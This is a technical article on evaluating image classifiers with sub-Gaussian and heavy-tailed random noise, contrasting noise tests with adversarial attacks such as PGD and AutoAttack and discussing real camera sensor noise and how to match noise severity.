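# Testing image classifiers with sub-Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise, and what such tests say about adversarial attacks

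## Random noise, adversarial attacks and the decision boundary

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Users want the label to stay the same when the picture changes slightly, and there are two common ways to test this. One is to add random noise to the picture many times and count how often the label changes. The other is to search for the small change that does the most harm, which is called an adversarial attack. Researchers use "robustness" for both, although a classifier can pass the random test almost perfectly and fail under attack on nearly every picture.

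### Pictures as points

A classifier receives a colour picture as a list of d numbers, the red, green and blue values of every pixel, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each picture $x$ is therefore a point in the d-dimensional cube $[0,1]^d$. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so d = 3,072. For a 224 by 224 picture, d = 150,528.

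The network computes a score $f_k(x)$ for every class $k$ and returns the class with the highest score, $g(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$. This rule divides the cube into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface between them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of points where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$. A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of $d$ changes, one for each value in $x$, and it changes the label if $x + \delta$ lies on the other side of the boundary.

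How large a perturbation is depends on the norm, the rule for boiling d changes down to one number. Three norms are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L1 norm of a perturbation is the total amount of change, the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. If every value in a CIFAR-10 picture changes by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale, the change has an L-infinity norm of 0.031, an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L1 norm of about 96. If instead one value goes from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, all three norms equal 1. This second change is much larger than the first in L-infinity but smaller in L2 and L1.

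The adversarial distance of a picture is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label:

$$r_p(x) = \min \{ \|\delta\|_p \;:\; g(x+\delta) \neq g(x) \}.$$

The size of the smallest adversarial perturbation is the distance from the picture to the decision boundary. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) stress in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that this distance depends heavily on the norm. Suppose a classifier answers "light" if the average of all 3,072 values in a picture is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, and is given a flat grey picture with every value at 0.52. Lowering every value by 0.02 brings the picture to the boundary, so the L-infinity distance is 0.02. The same change has an L2 norm of 1.11, which is the smallest that reaches the boundary. The L1 distance is about 61, and setting 119 of the values to 0 while leaving the other 2,953 alone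 crosses the boundary with about the same L1 norm.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

Researchers usually cannot compute the adversarial distance exactly for a large network, so they fix a budget $\varepsilon$, a cap on the norm of the perturbation, and search within it for a perturbation that changes the label. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which allows every value in the image to change by up to eight brightness steps. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) also require the perturbed image to be valid, with all values between 0 and 1.

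The best-known search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. It works on the loss $L$, the quantity that training makes small and that is large when the network puts little probability on the correct label $y$. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it makes the loss grow. PGD starts at a random point within the budget. It moves every value one small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, pulls back any value that has strayed outside the allowed range, and repeats:

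$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Pi$ for the pulling back. (The name is a little confusing, since the method climbs the loss; it descends on the loss with its sign reversed.)

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. On this evidence, they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up less well on other people's defences. Croce and Hein traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and some to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost completely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so the attack has no direction to move in. On one CIFAR-10 defence where PGD had been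 ineffective, they divided all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change any label. PGD then gave a far more accurate picture of the network's weakness.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is now a standard stronger test. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss; FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary; and Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It brought accuracy below the originally reported figure in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence, and researchers still use it that way. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, applies it to 1,024 validation images for each model.

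A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed attack does not prove that there is none. Adversarial robustness is usually measured as the share of test pictures still classified correctly under the strongest attack found within a stated budget. This share is therefore an upper estimate, which a better attack could lower.

### The noise test

In a noise test, the tester draws a perturbation from a fixed probability distribution without using any information about the model, adds it to the image, clips the pixel values to $[0, 1]$, and records the model's label. The tester repeats this $n$ times, and the fraction of wrong labels estimates the failure probability.

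A noise test draws its noise independently of the network. Adversarial attacks can also use randomness, but that does not make them noise tests. PGD starts at a random point, and Square Attack proposes random changes but keeps only those that bring the network closer to a mistake.

For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, the question that an attack tries to settle is whether any perturbation in the budget changes the answer:

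$$\exists\, \delta \;\text{ with }\; \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d,\;\; g(x+\delta) \neq y\;?$$

For noise with distribution $\nu$, the tester asks with what probability a random perturbation changes it:

$$P_{\text{fail}}(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim \nu}\big[\, g(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)) \neq y \,\big].$$

Probabilistic robustness is one minus this failure probability. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) traces the statistical framework to Webb and colleagues in 2018. Adversarial attacks and random noise can give very different results, as the toy classifier shows. An attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 succeeds, since a perturbation of 0.02 is enough. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 almost never causes an error, because its positive and negative changes cancel in the average.

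Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, describes the failure probability more intuitively as the proportion of adversarial examples, meaning perturbed pictures with a changed label, among all the pictures within the budget. This is true only if the noise is uniform over the budget. Any other distribution weights some parts of the space more than others, so two testers using different noise distributions can correctly report different failure probabilities for the same classifier and budget.

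*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) notes that definitions in the literature usually confine the noise to the budget as well. If no perturbation within the budget changes the label, noise confined to it has a failure probability of exactly zero. But finding no failures in sampled noise does not prove that no attack exists, since harmful perturbations may be too rare for sampling to hit. A proof that no attack works within the budget also doesn't settle how the classifier handles ordinary Gaussian noise, which can exceed the budget. About 32% of Gaussian values exceed one standard deviation in size, so with 3,072 values per draw, practically every draw at a standard deviation of 8/255 falls outside the L-infinity budget of 8/255.

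In *PRBench*, a benchmark of probabilistic robustness (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the averages under noise cover only pictures that the network initially classified correctly, while accuracy under attack counts all test pictures. The percentages in the two columns are therefore not directly comparable.

### Thin tails and heavy tails

The tester chooses the noise distribution $\nu$. In the simplest version, the tester draws each of the d values independently from one distribution centred on zero. The choices then differ mostly in their tails, that is, in how quickly large values become rare.

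A random number $X$ with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy $\sigma^2$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}] \le e^{\sigma^2 s^2/2} \quad \text{for every real } s.$$

The left side is the moment-generating function, an average in which large values carry exponentially growing weight. The right side is what a Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2$ gives. A bound on the tails follows in two lines, as in the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023). For any $s > 0$, Markov's inequality gives $\Pr(X > t) \le e^{-st}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}] \le e^{\sigma^2 s^2/2 - st}$. The choice $s = t/\sigma^2$ makes the last expression as small as possible, and so

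$$\Pr(X > t) \le e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

with the same bound for $\Pr(X < -t)$. The argument also runs backwards at the cost of a constant: zero-mean noise that obeys both tail bounds is sub-Gaussian with a proxy of at most $8\sigma^2$.

All bounded noise with mean zero is sub-Gaussian. By Hoeffding's lemma, such noise on an interval $[a,b]$ has a variance proxy of $(b-a)^2/4$. This proxy is an upper bound on the variance and need not equal it. For uniform noise between $-c$ and $c$, the proxy is $c^2$ but the variance is $c^2/3$. Clipping bounds the change to every pixel value, even when the noise is heavy-tailed, so "sub-Gaussian" and "heavy-tailed" here describe the noise before clipping.

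Noise is heavy-tailed if its moment-generating function is infinite however gentle the weighting. For noise symmetric about zero, this means

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}] = \infty \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0.$$

A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. This is the definition in both *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) and *Tube formula for spherically contoured random fields with subexponential marginals* (2025). One example is Student-t noise, whose tails fall like $t^{-k}$, where $k$ is a parameter called the degrees of freedom. It approaches Gaussian noise as $k$ grows, but it is heavy-tailed for every finite $k$. With $k = 1$ it is Cauchy noise, whose tails fall so slowly that it has neither a mean nor a finite variance.

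The table lists each distribution in its standard form, with scale 1. It also gives the expected number of values, out of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture, that would receive noise more than ten times the scale.

| Noise | Chance that a value exceeds t in size | Class | Values beyond ten times the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | zero once t reaches 1 | sub-Gaussian | 0 |
| Gaussian | at most $2e^{-t^2/2}$ | sub-Gaussian | about $5 \times 10^{-20}$ |
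| Laplace | $e^{-t}$ | neither | 0.14 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | falls like $t^{-3}$ | heavy-tailed | 6.5 |
| Cauchy | about $2/(\pi t)$ for large t | heavy-tailed | 195 |

Cauchy noise with a scale of 8/255, or eight brightness steps, would move about 195 values by more than 80 steps, which is ten times the scale. Yet half of all the values would move by fewer than eight steps. Gaussian noise at the same scale would in practice never move a value by more than 80 steps.

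Laplace noise falls between the sub-Gaussian and heavy-tailed classes. Its moment-generating function is $1/(1-s^2)$ when $s$ lies between −1 and 1, and infinite otherwise. A sub-Gaussian distribution needs a finite value for every $s$, and a heavy-tailed one needs an infinite value for every positive $s$. These terms are not always used consistently. *High-Dimensional Statistics* describes Laplace tails as "heavier" than Gaussian, which is correct but easy to misread as "heavy". *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats the Laplace distribution as a borderline member of the "subexponential" class, whose tails decline more slowly than an exponential. In the lecture notes, "sub-exponential" means tails no heavier than Laplace, which is nearly the opposite. Some writers also reserve "heavy-tailed" for infinite variance, which would exclude Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom.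 In a paper on classifiers, the name of the distribution is therefore a more reliable guide than the phrase "heavy-tailed noise".

### Accidents and opponents

Random noise represents accidents unrelated to the model, such as a grainy sensor or a corrupted bit. An attack represents an opponent, or the worst case when there is no opponent. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) distinguish average-case performance on "classifier-agnostic" perturbations from worst-case performance on "classifier-tailored" ones. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, is a fixed, publicly available set of corrupted images that can be used to test any network, whereas an attacker has to search for each network's worst case separately.

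Whether a developer needs to test against random noise or worst-case perturbations depends on who or what will alter the images. Zhao argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary in benign settings, where it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable threshold. That seems right as long as the test distribution resembles the accidental changes that will occur. But a low risk of failure under random noise gives no assurance against an attacker, who needs only one perturbation that works, however rare. Fawzi and colleagues object that a worst-case attack assumes full knowledge of the model, which an attacker may not have, though Square Attack shows that access to the model's outputs can be enough. Worst-case guarantees are also useful when there is no attacker. If accidental changes are sure to stay within the perturbation budget but their distribution is unknown, a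 proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label covers every distribution they could have.

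## Choosing a noise distribution and what it simulates

A noise test is meant to imitate accidents, so choosing a distribution starts with the process that causes them. The table lists the usual distributions and a process that produces each, where $c$ is the scale.

| Noise | Density | A process that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $\frac{1}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/(2c^2)}$ | sum of many small disturbances |
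| Uniform | $\frac{1}{2c}$ between $-c$ and $c$ | rounding |
| Laplace | $\frac{1}{2c}\,e^{-\lvert x\rvert/c}$ | difference of two exponential quantities |
| Student-t, k degrees of freedom | proportional to $\left(1+\frac{x^2}{kc^2}\right)^{-(k+1)/2}$ | Gaussian noise of varying strength |
| Cauchy | $\frac{1}{\pi c\,(1+x^2/c^2)}$ | ratio of two Gaussian quantities |
| Alpha-stable | no simple formula for most alpha | sum of many disturbances with infinite variance |
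| Salt-and-pepper | a value becomes 0 or 1 with probability p | dead pixels, transmission errors |

### Thin-tailed noise

Gaussian noise is popular because of the central limit theorem. If $n$ independent disturbances have mean zero and the same finite variance, their sum divided by $\sqrt{n}$ approaches a Gaussian as $n$ grows, whatever the shape of their distribution. The standard example is the noise produced by the random motion of electrons in a warm circuit. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, add that the Gaussian is attractive because it has the greatest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and variance, so it adds the least information beyond those two numbers.

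Uniform noise imitates rounding. A camera rounds a voltage to a whole number of steps, and *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2021) treats the error as uniform between minus half a step and plus half a step. Uniform noise between −8/255 and 8/255 is 16 times as wide as the rounding error in an 8-bit picture, and corresponds to storing the picture with about 16 brightness levels instead of 256. Real rounding differs from independent uniform noise because it gives pixels of equal value the same error, so it turns a smooth sky into visible bands instead of making it grainy.

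Laplace noise, whose density has a sharp peak at zero, can arise in synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from reflected radio waves. Under the basic model in *A Generalized Gaussian Extension to the Rician Distribution for SAR Image Modeling* (2020), the intensity of a pixel in a single exposure follows an exponential distribution. The difference in intensity between two independent exposures of the same unchanged spot then follows a Laplace distribution.

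Franceschi and colleagues draw noise uniformly from the L1 ball, the set of all perturbations whose L1 norm stays below a limit, and present it as a model of salt-and-pepper noise. In an image with thousands of values, this noise behaves almost exactly like independent Laplace noise. About 37% of the values exceed the Laplace scale parameter in magnitude, and the largest of 3,072 values is typically eight or nine times the scale. This noise is far denser than real salt-and-pepper noise, which leaves most pixels unchanged.

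### Heavy-tailed noise

Student-t noise is Gaussian noise whose strength varies at random from one draw to the next. The degrees of freedom $k$ control how much the strength varies, and so how heavy the tails are. *Perturbation-Regularized Open-Vocabulary Remote Sensing Segmentation with Unified Multi-Domain Evaluation* (2026) uses $k$ to adjust the tails in this way, but applies the noise to a network's internal features rather than to pixels.

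Cauchy noise, which is Student-t noise with $k = 1$, also belongs to the alpha-stable family. Most members have no simple density, but the symmetric ones have a simple characteristic function, the average of $e^{itX}$:

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{itX}] = e^{-|ct|^\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 2.$$

When independent variables are added, their characteristic functions multiply. The sum of $n$ independent variables with characteristic function $e^{-|ct|^\alpha}$ therefore has characteristic function $e^{-n|ct|^\alpha}$. This is the same distribution with scale $n^{1/\alpha}c$, which is why the distribution is called stable. For Cauchy noise ($\alpha = 1$), the sum of $n$ values has scale $nc$, so their average has scale $c$, the same as a single value.

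The generalised central limit theorem explains why such noise might occur in nature. Suppose the chance that a disturbance exceeds $t$ falls like $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 2, so that the variance is infinite. The largest of $n$ disturbances is then of the order of $n^{1/\alpha}$, since about one in $n$ exceeds that size. The sum grows at the same rate, so a few very large disturbances dominate it however many terms there are. The sum, centred where necessary and divided by $n^{1/\alpha}$, approaches an $\alpha$-stable distribution. Yuan and colleagues state the theorem for any independent and identically distributed variables, but the sum converges only if the tails are regular in this way.

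They list telephone lines, laser gyroscopes and powerline communication among the systems where researchers have modelled noise as alpha-stable, but none of these is a camera. Infinite variance is also an idealisation, because every physical device has a largest value it can record.

### Salt-and-pepper noise

Salt-and-pepper noise replaces randomly chosen values with the minimum or maximum and leaves the rest unchanged. Pixels stuck at black or white produce this noise, and transmission errors can too, although flipping a single bit in an 8-bit value changes it by 1 to 128 brightness steps and doesn't necessarily make it black or white. Like all bounded noise, salt-and-pepper noise is sub-Gaussian once its mean is subtracted, even though it looks much like clipped Cauchy noise in an image.

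In *HOLE* (2025), a ResNet-50, a common image-classifying network, scored 89.5% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 63.0% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under salt-and-pepper noise, which set a tenth of the pixels to extreme values, it scored 10.0%, no better than guessing among the ten classes. But the salt-and-pepper noise was also stronger. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, its mean squared change was at least 2.5 times that of the Gaussian noise, so the gap in accuracy cannot be attributed entirely to the shape of the noise distribution.

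### Do real sensors have heavy tails?

The most direct evidence comes from photographs that Wei and colleagues took in a dark room with the lens cap on and the shortest exposure, so that only the camera's own electronics produced a signal. They subtracted the average of each colour and of each row, then fitted two models to the remaining "read noise". A Gaussian fitted most of the values but not the extremes. The Tukey lambda distribution, a more flexible family, fitted much better, raising the goodness of fit $R^2$ from 0.886 to 0.972 in one example. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020), an earlier version of the work, had reported the same fit.

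These figures establish that the tails are heavier than Gaussian, which is a weaker finding than "heavy-tailed". The Tukey lambda family gives the value that a fraction $p$ of the noise falls below as

$$Q(p) = \frac{p^\lambda - (1-p)^\lambda}{\lambda},$$

stretched by a scale. At $\lambda = 0.14$ it is close to a Gaussian, and Wei and colleagues call it heavy-tailed for anything lower. Yet for every positive $\lambda$ the formula keeps all values between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$, so the noise is bounded and hence sub-Gaussian. Only a negative $\lambda$ gives tails that fall like a power of $t$. The best $\lambda$ also differed from camera to camera, so no single distribution would represent them all.

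Wei and colleagues then tested how much the tails matter. They trained networks on simulated noise to clean up dark photographs, and tested them on real ones. The scores are in decibels, and a higher score means the result is closer to a well-lit reference. For photographs with 1/250 of the reference exposure, replacing Gaussian read noise with the long-tailed version raised the score from 37.27 to 38.20. Adding a constant offset for each colour raised it further, to 40.44. For this task, correcting the average of the noise improved the score more than correcting its tails.

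Random telegraph noise is one likely cause of the long tails. It occurs when a defect in a pixel's transistor captures and releases single electrons. Layden, Harbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal mitigation of random telegraph noise for improved photometry*, explain how this affects the image. The camera reads each pixel before and after the charge from the light arrives and takes the difference. If the defect changes state between the readings, the difference shifts up or down by a fixed amount $d$, so the pixel's noise has three Gaussian peaks, at $-d$, 0 and $d$. *Scientific CMOS sensors in Astronomy* (2023) shows such a pixel, with a main peak at 171 units and smaller ones at 110 and 230.

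Layden and colleagues took 5,000 dark frames with each camera and looked for pixels with this pattern. They found it in 3.9% to 5.0% of the pixels in three cameras with the same Sony sensor, and in 2.8% and 3.9% of the pixels in two other sensor types. In one of the Sony cameras the median pixel had a noise level of 1.24 electrons, but the root mean square over all pixels was 1.68, because a minority of pixels were much noisier than the rest.

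Each pixel's noise is still sub-Gaussian. A jump of at most $d$ in either direction has a variance proxy of at most $d^2$, by Hoeffding's lemma, and adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ brings the total to at most $\sigma^2 + d^2$. The long tail comes from pooling pixels with very different noise levels. According to *Introducing the Condor Array Telescope* (2023), the noisiest pixels can reach 10 or even 100 times the median level, and each pixel's level is very stable over time. The same pixels are therefore the noisiest in every picture, whereas independent Cauchy noise puts the largest errors in different pixels on each draw. A closer simulation would draw a map of noise levels once and reuse it for every picture. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) criticises the common practice, in simulations of camera noise, of calibrating one noise level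 for the whole sensor.

The effect is also tiny in daylight. At the setting that Layden and colleagues used, a pixel of the Sony sensor holds about 20,000 electrons. A jump of six electrons, the size in one of their simulations, is less than a tenth of one brightness step in an 8-bit picture. The number of detectable cases can also change with temperature. *Characterization of Random Telegraph Noise in an H2RG X-ray Hybrid CMOS Detector* (2025) reports fewer at 160 kelvin than at 140, because ordinary read noise hid the smaller jumps.

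The evidence that radar noise is heavy-tailed is weaker than the literature on classifiers suggests. Yuan and colleagues describe speckle, the graininess of radar images, as heavy-tailed noise. In the basic model, however, many similar reflectors contribute to each pixel, so the central limit theorem applies. The amplitude then follows a Rayleigh distribution, whose tails are as thin as a Gaussian's, and the intensity follows an exponential distribution, which is only on the borderline of being heavy-tailed. *A Generalized Gaussian Extension to the Rician Distribution for SAR Image Modeling* assumes that the reflected signal has heavy tails. *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for computing the MLE* (2023) likewise assumes alpha-stable signals, and cites earlier applications to sea clutter and ship detection. Such models may describe scenes with a few very bright reflectors well, but a good fit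 over the range that a receiver records cannot show that the variance is infinite.

There is good evidence that noise in raw data from dark scenes has heavier tails than a Gaussian. This evidence does little to justify Cauchy noise as a model of ordinary photographs, which the camera has also processed before a classifier receives them. Cauchy noise is easier to defend as a stress test for occasional extreme pixels.

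### A few wild pixels or a few ruined pictures

"Cauchy noise" can describe two very different tests. In both, the noise for the $i$-th image value is $\delta_i = S_i Z_i$, where the $Z_i$ are independent standard Gaussian draws and $S_i$ is a random strength. If $S_i = c/|G_i|$, where $G_i$ is another independent standard Gaussian draw, then $\delta_i$ is Cauchy with scale $c$. The tester can draw a new strength for every value or use one strength $S$ for the whole image. The noise on any single value has the same Cauchy distribution in both tests.

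Drawing a new noise strength for each value produces very different pictures from drawing one strength per picture. On CIFAR-10 with a scale of 8/255, noise with a new strength for each value would move close to the expected 195 values by more than 80 brightness steps in practically every picture. With one strength per picture, half the pictures receive Gaussian noise with a standard deviation below 12 steps, and about 8% receive noise with one above 80 steps, which ruins the whole picture.

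The failure rate in the second case follows from ordinary Gaussian tests. Let

$$F(s) = \Pr\big[\,g(\mathrm{clip}(x + sZ)) \neq y\,\big]$$

be the chance that Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ makes the classifier wrong on picture $x$. Once the strength has come out as $s$, the noise is Gaussian with that standard deviation, and the chance of failure is $F(s)$. Averaging over the possible strengths, whose density is $h$, gives

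$$P_{\text{fail}}(x) = \mathbb{E}[F(S)] = \int_0^\infty F(s)\,h(s)\,ds.$$

A tester who has measured $F$ at enough strengths can therefore calculate the failure rate for any distribution of strengths without running the classifier again. This doesn't work when the strength varies from pixel to pixel, because each image then mixes many strengths.

The two tests can give very different failure rates, even for the toy classifier that tells light pictures from dark ones by their average. On its flat grey picture, with a Cauchy scale of 8/255 and clipping, drawing one strength per picture gives a failure rate of about 1%, nearly all of it from ruined pictures. Drawing a new strength for each value gives less than one failure in a trillion draws, because clipping limits every change to about half the range and the changes cancel in the average. Without clipping, this second test would have a failure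 rate of 32%, because the average of the Cauchy values would be as widely spread as a single value. With clipping, a network that reacts strongly to a few extreme pixels could still fail more often on the second test than on the first.

Noise whose strength varies independently at each pixel resembles scattered glitches, and noise with one strength shared across the picture resembles changes in light or camera settings between pictures. The simulation by Wei and colleagues contains both. It draws the camera's amplification once per picture, draws the strength of the read noise to match, and then adds long-tailed noise to each pixel. Yuan and colleagues draw alpha-stable noise independently for every pixel. In the literature on stable distributions, "sub-Gaussian alpha-stable" noise is heavy-tailed despite its name. It is Gaussian noise with a single shared strength drawn from a heavy-tailed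 distribution.

### Cauchy noise with added spikes

*Robust Learning under Non-Gaussian Noise with Adaptive Log-Correntropy Loss* (Kundu, Kanjilal and Uysal, 2026) tests a new training method with a combination of two kinds of noise. Every value receives Cauchy noise with scale $\gamma$, and a random fraction $P$ of the values also receives a spike of $+M$ or $-M$. For colour pictures, the high setting is $\gamma = 0.2$, $P = 0.02$ and $M = 0.5$, and the low setting divides all three by ten.

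At these settings, the rare spikes hardly stand out from the dense background of Cauchy noise. The chance that a Cauchy value exceeds the spike size $M$ in magnitude is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(\gamma/M)$, which is 24% at both colour settings. At the low setting, a CIFAR-10 picture has about six added spikes and about 740 larger background values. The results therefore mostly reflect the Cauchy noise. Reducing the scale of Cauchy noise makes it milder but doesn't change the shape of its tails, although Kundu and colleagues describe their low setting for greyscale pictures as close to Gaussian.

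They acknowledge that their model leaves out noise that is asymmetric, multimodal (with several peaks) or correlated over time. These omissions matter for telegraph noise, which has three peaks. In two of the three sensor types that Layden and colleagues studied, upward jumps were common and downward jumps almost absent. The affected pixels also stay noisy from one frame to the next, which matters for a classifier that processes video.

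### What independent pixel noise leaves out

If the tester draws the noise for each pixel independently, all the candidates in the table also miss the correlation between neighbouring pixels' errors in real images. Wei and colleagues found horizontal stripes in their dark frames, which they simulate by drawing one Gaussian offset for each row and adding it to every pixel in that row.

Correlation in the noise can matter more than its tails. In the toy example, independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 practically never causes an error. If all the values in a row share one draw, only 32 independent draws can cancel out, and the classifier fails about once in 6,400 tests. If the whole picture shares one draw, as in a random change of brightness, it fails 26% of the time. The distribution for each pixel is the same in all three cases. Franceschi and colleagues allow for correlation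 by giving Gaussian noise an arbitrary covariance matrix, which describes how strongly each pair of values varies together.

Noise can also depend on the picture. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number reaching a pixel follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If a pixel receives 100 photons on average, the standard deviation is 10, or 10% of the signal. At an average of 10,000 photons, it is 100, or 1%. Bright areas therefore have more absolute noise but less relative noise, and brightening a dark photograph makes its noise obvious. Adding noise of the same strength everywhere does not reproduce this pattern. *HOLE* includes two signal-dependent tests, one with Poisson noise and one with a form of speckle that multiplies each value by a random factor close to 1.

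### When nobody knows the distribution

A developer may have no measurements to guide the choice. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, which appeared in November 2025, proposes searching for the distribution that does the most harm. For a set $\mathcal{P}$ of allowed distributions, its measure is the lowest probability of a correct answer that any of them produces:

$$\inf_{\nu \in \mathcal{P}} \; \Pr_{\delta \sim \nu}\big[\,g(x+\delta) = y\,\big].$$

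This value is at most the probabilistic robustness for each distribution in the set, and at least the adversarial robustness for the same budget. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, the value equals adversarial robustness, because the search can put all the probability on one successful attack. The meaning of the value therefore depends on which distributions the tester allows.

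The method searches among mixtures of 3, 7 or 12 Gaussians. A small neural network sets the weight, centre and spread of each Gaussian, and can adapt them to the image, its correct label, both or neither. To keep the computation manageable, the method draws the noise in a space of 128 or 256 dimensions and enlarges it to the size of the image by smooth interpolation. It then keeps every change within an L-infinity budget. Training adjusts the small network, but not the classifier, to lower the classifier's score for the correct label relative to the highest-scoring wrong label. After training, the method adds fresh noise to the test images and counts how many the classifier labels correctly.

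On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, a ResNet-18 kept the correct label in 97.2% of draws under uniform noise, 95.3% under Gaussian noise and 95.1% under Laplace noise, counting only pictures it had originally classified correctly. The figure was 76.3% under the noise that the search found and zero under AutoAttack.

The 76.3% is a less cautious estimate than it may seem, because a search can miss the worst distribution. Noise that adapts to each picture can always do at least as much harm as one distribution for all pictures. Yet with seven Gaussians, the search for picture-dependent noise left 84.2% of answers correct, while the search for a single common distribution left 73.3%. Noise that adapted only to the label did the most harm, leaving 64.9%, even though the 76.3% comes from noise that adapts to both picture and label. Several of these figures must therefore be above the true minimum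 for their kind of noise. The paper bounds the error from using a limited number of Gaussians, but if $\mathcal{P}$ includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, the bound is 100 percentage points, the largest error possible.

The method learns its noise from labelled pictures and the classifier's own gradients, not from measurements of real noise, so it is partway between a noise test and an attack. Its budget lets no pixel change by more than 16/255, which rules out heavy-tailed noise such as dead pixels and Cauchy outliers. Its interpolation also produces smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, while the comparison noise is independent from pixel to pixel. That correlation alone may account for some of the drop from about 95% to 76.3%.

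## Setting the severity and clipping the image

After choosing a distribution, the tester chooses how strong to make the noise. The standard deviation alone sets the strength of Gaussian noise. Cauchy noise has no standard deviation, so the two cannot be compared at equal standard deviation before clipping.

Measuring the standard deviation of the drawn values doesn't solve the problem. In a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 independent Cauchy values, the largest is typically about 2,000 times the scale, and it largely determines the measured standard deviation. At the same noise setting, that measurement would be below 27 times the scale in one picture in ten and above 350 times the scale in another one in ten.

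### One grey pixel

Take a mid-grey pixel with value 0.5, halfway between black and white. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 saturates it, meaning that it pushes the pixel all the way to black or white, only when the noise exceeds five standard deviations. This happens about 6 times in 10 million draws. For Cauchy noise with a scale of 0.1, the chance is

$$\Pr(|X| \ge 0.5) = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.126,$$

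or about one draw in eight.

Clipping stops every change at $a = 0.5$, so the mean squared change is finite even for Cauchy noise. With scale $c$ it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(X^2, a^2)] = \frac{2c}{\pi}\Big(a - c\arctan\frac{a}{c}\Big) + a^2\Big(1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{a}{c}\Big).$$

The first term comes from draws that stay within the valid range and the second from draws that saturate the pixel. For $c = 0.1$, the terms are 0.0231 and 0.0314. Their sum, the mean squared change, is 0.0545, so the root-mean-square (RMS) change is 0.233, compared with 0.10 for the Gaussian noise. The Cauchy noise therefore has more than five times the mean squared change of the Gaussian noise at the same nominal scale, and the one pixel in eight that saturates accounts for 58% of the Cauchy total.

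### What to hold equal

To compare thin and heavy tails fairly, a tester has to decide which property the two kinds of noise should share. The table shows how much this choice matters. Each row gives the Cauchy noise that matches Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on one property. The Gaussian noise has a median change of 0.067, an RMS change of 0.10 and almost no saturation. All figures are for mid-grey pixels, and the last row shows a typical draw for a CIFAR-10 picture.

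| Property held equal | Cauchy scale | Median change | Pixels saturated | RMS change after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.100 | 0.100 | 12.6% | 0.233 |
| Median absolute value | 0.067 | 0.067 | 8.5% | 0.197 |
| RMS change after clipping | 0.016 | 0.016 | 2.0% | 0.100 |
| L2 norm before clipping | about 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.2% | 0.03 |

The noise scales set by these matching rules differ by a factor of more than 60, so the same classifier could look fragile to heavy-tailed noise under the first rule and almost unaffected by it under the last.

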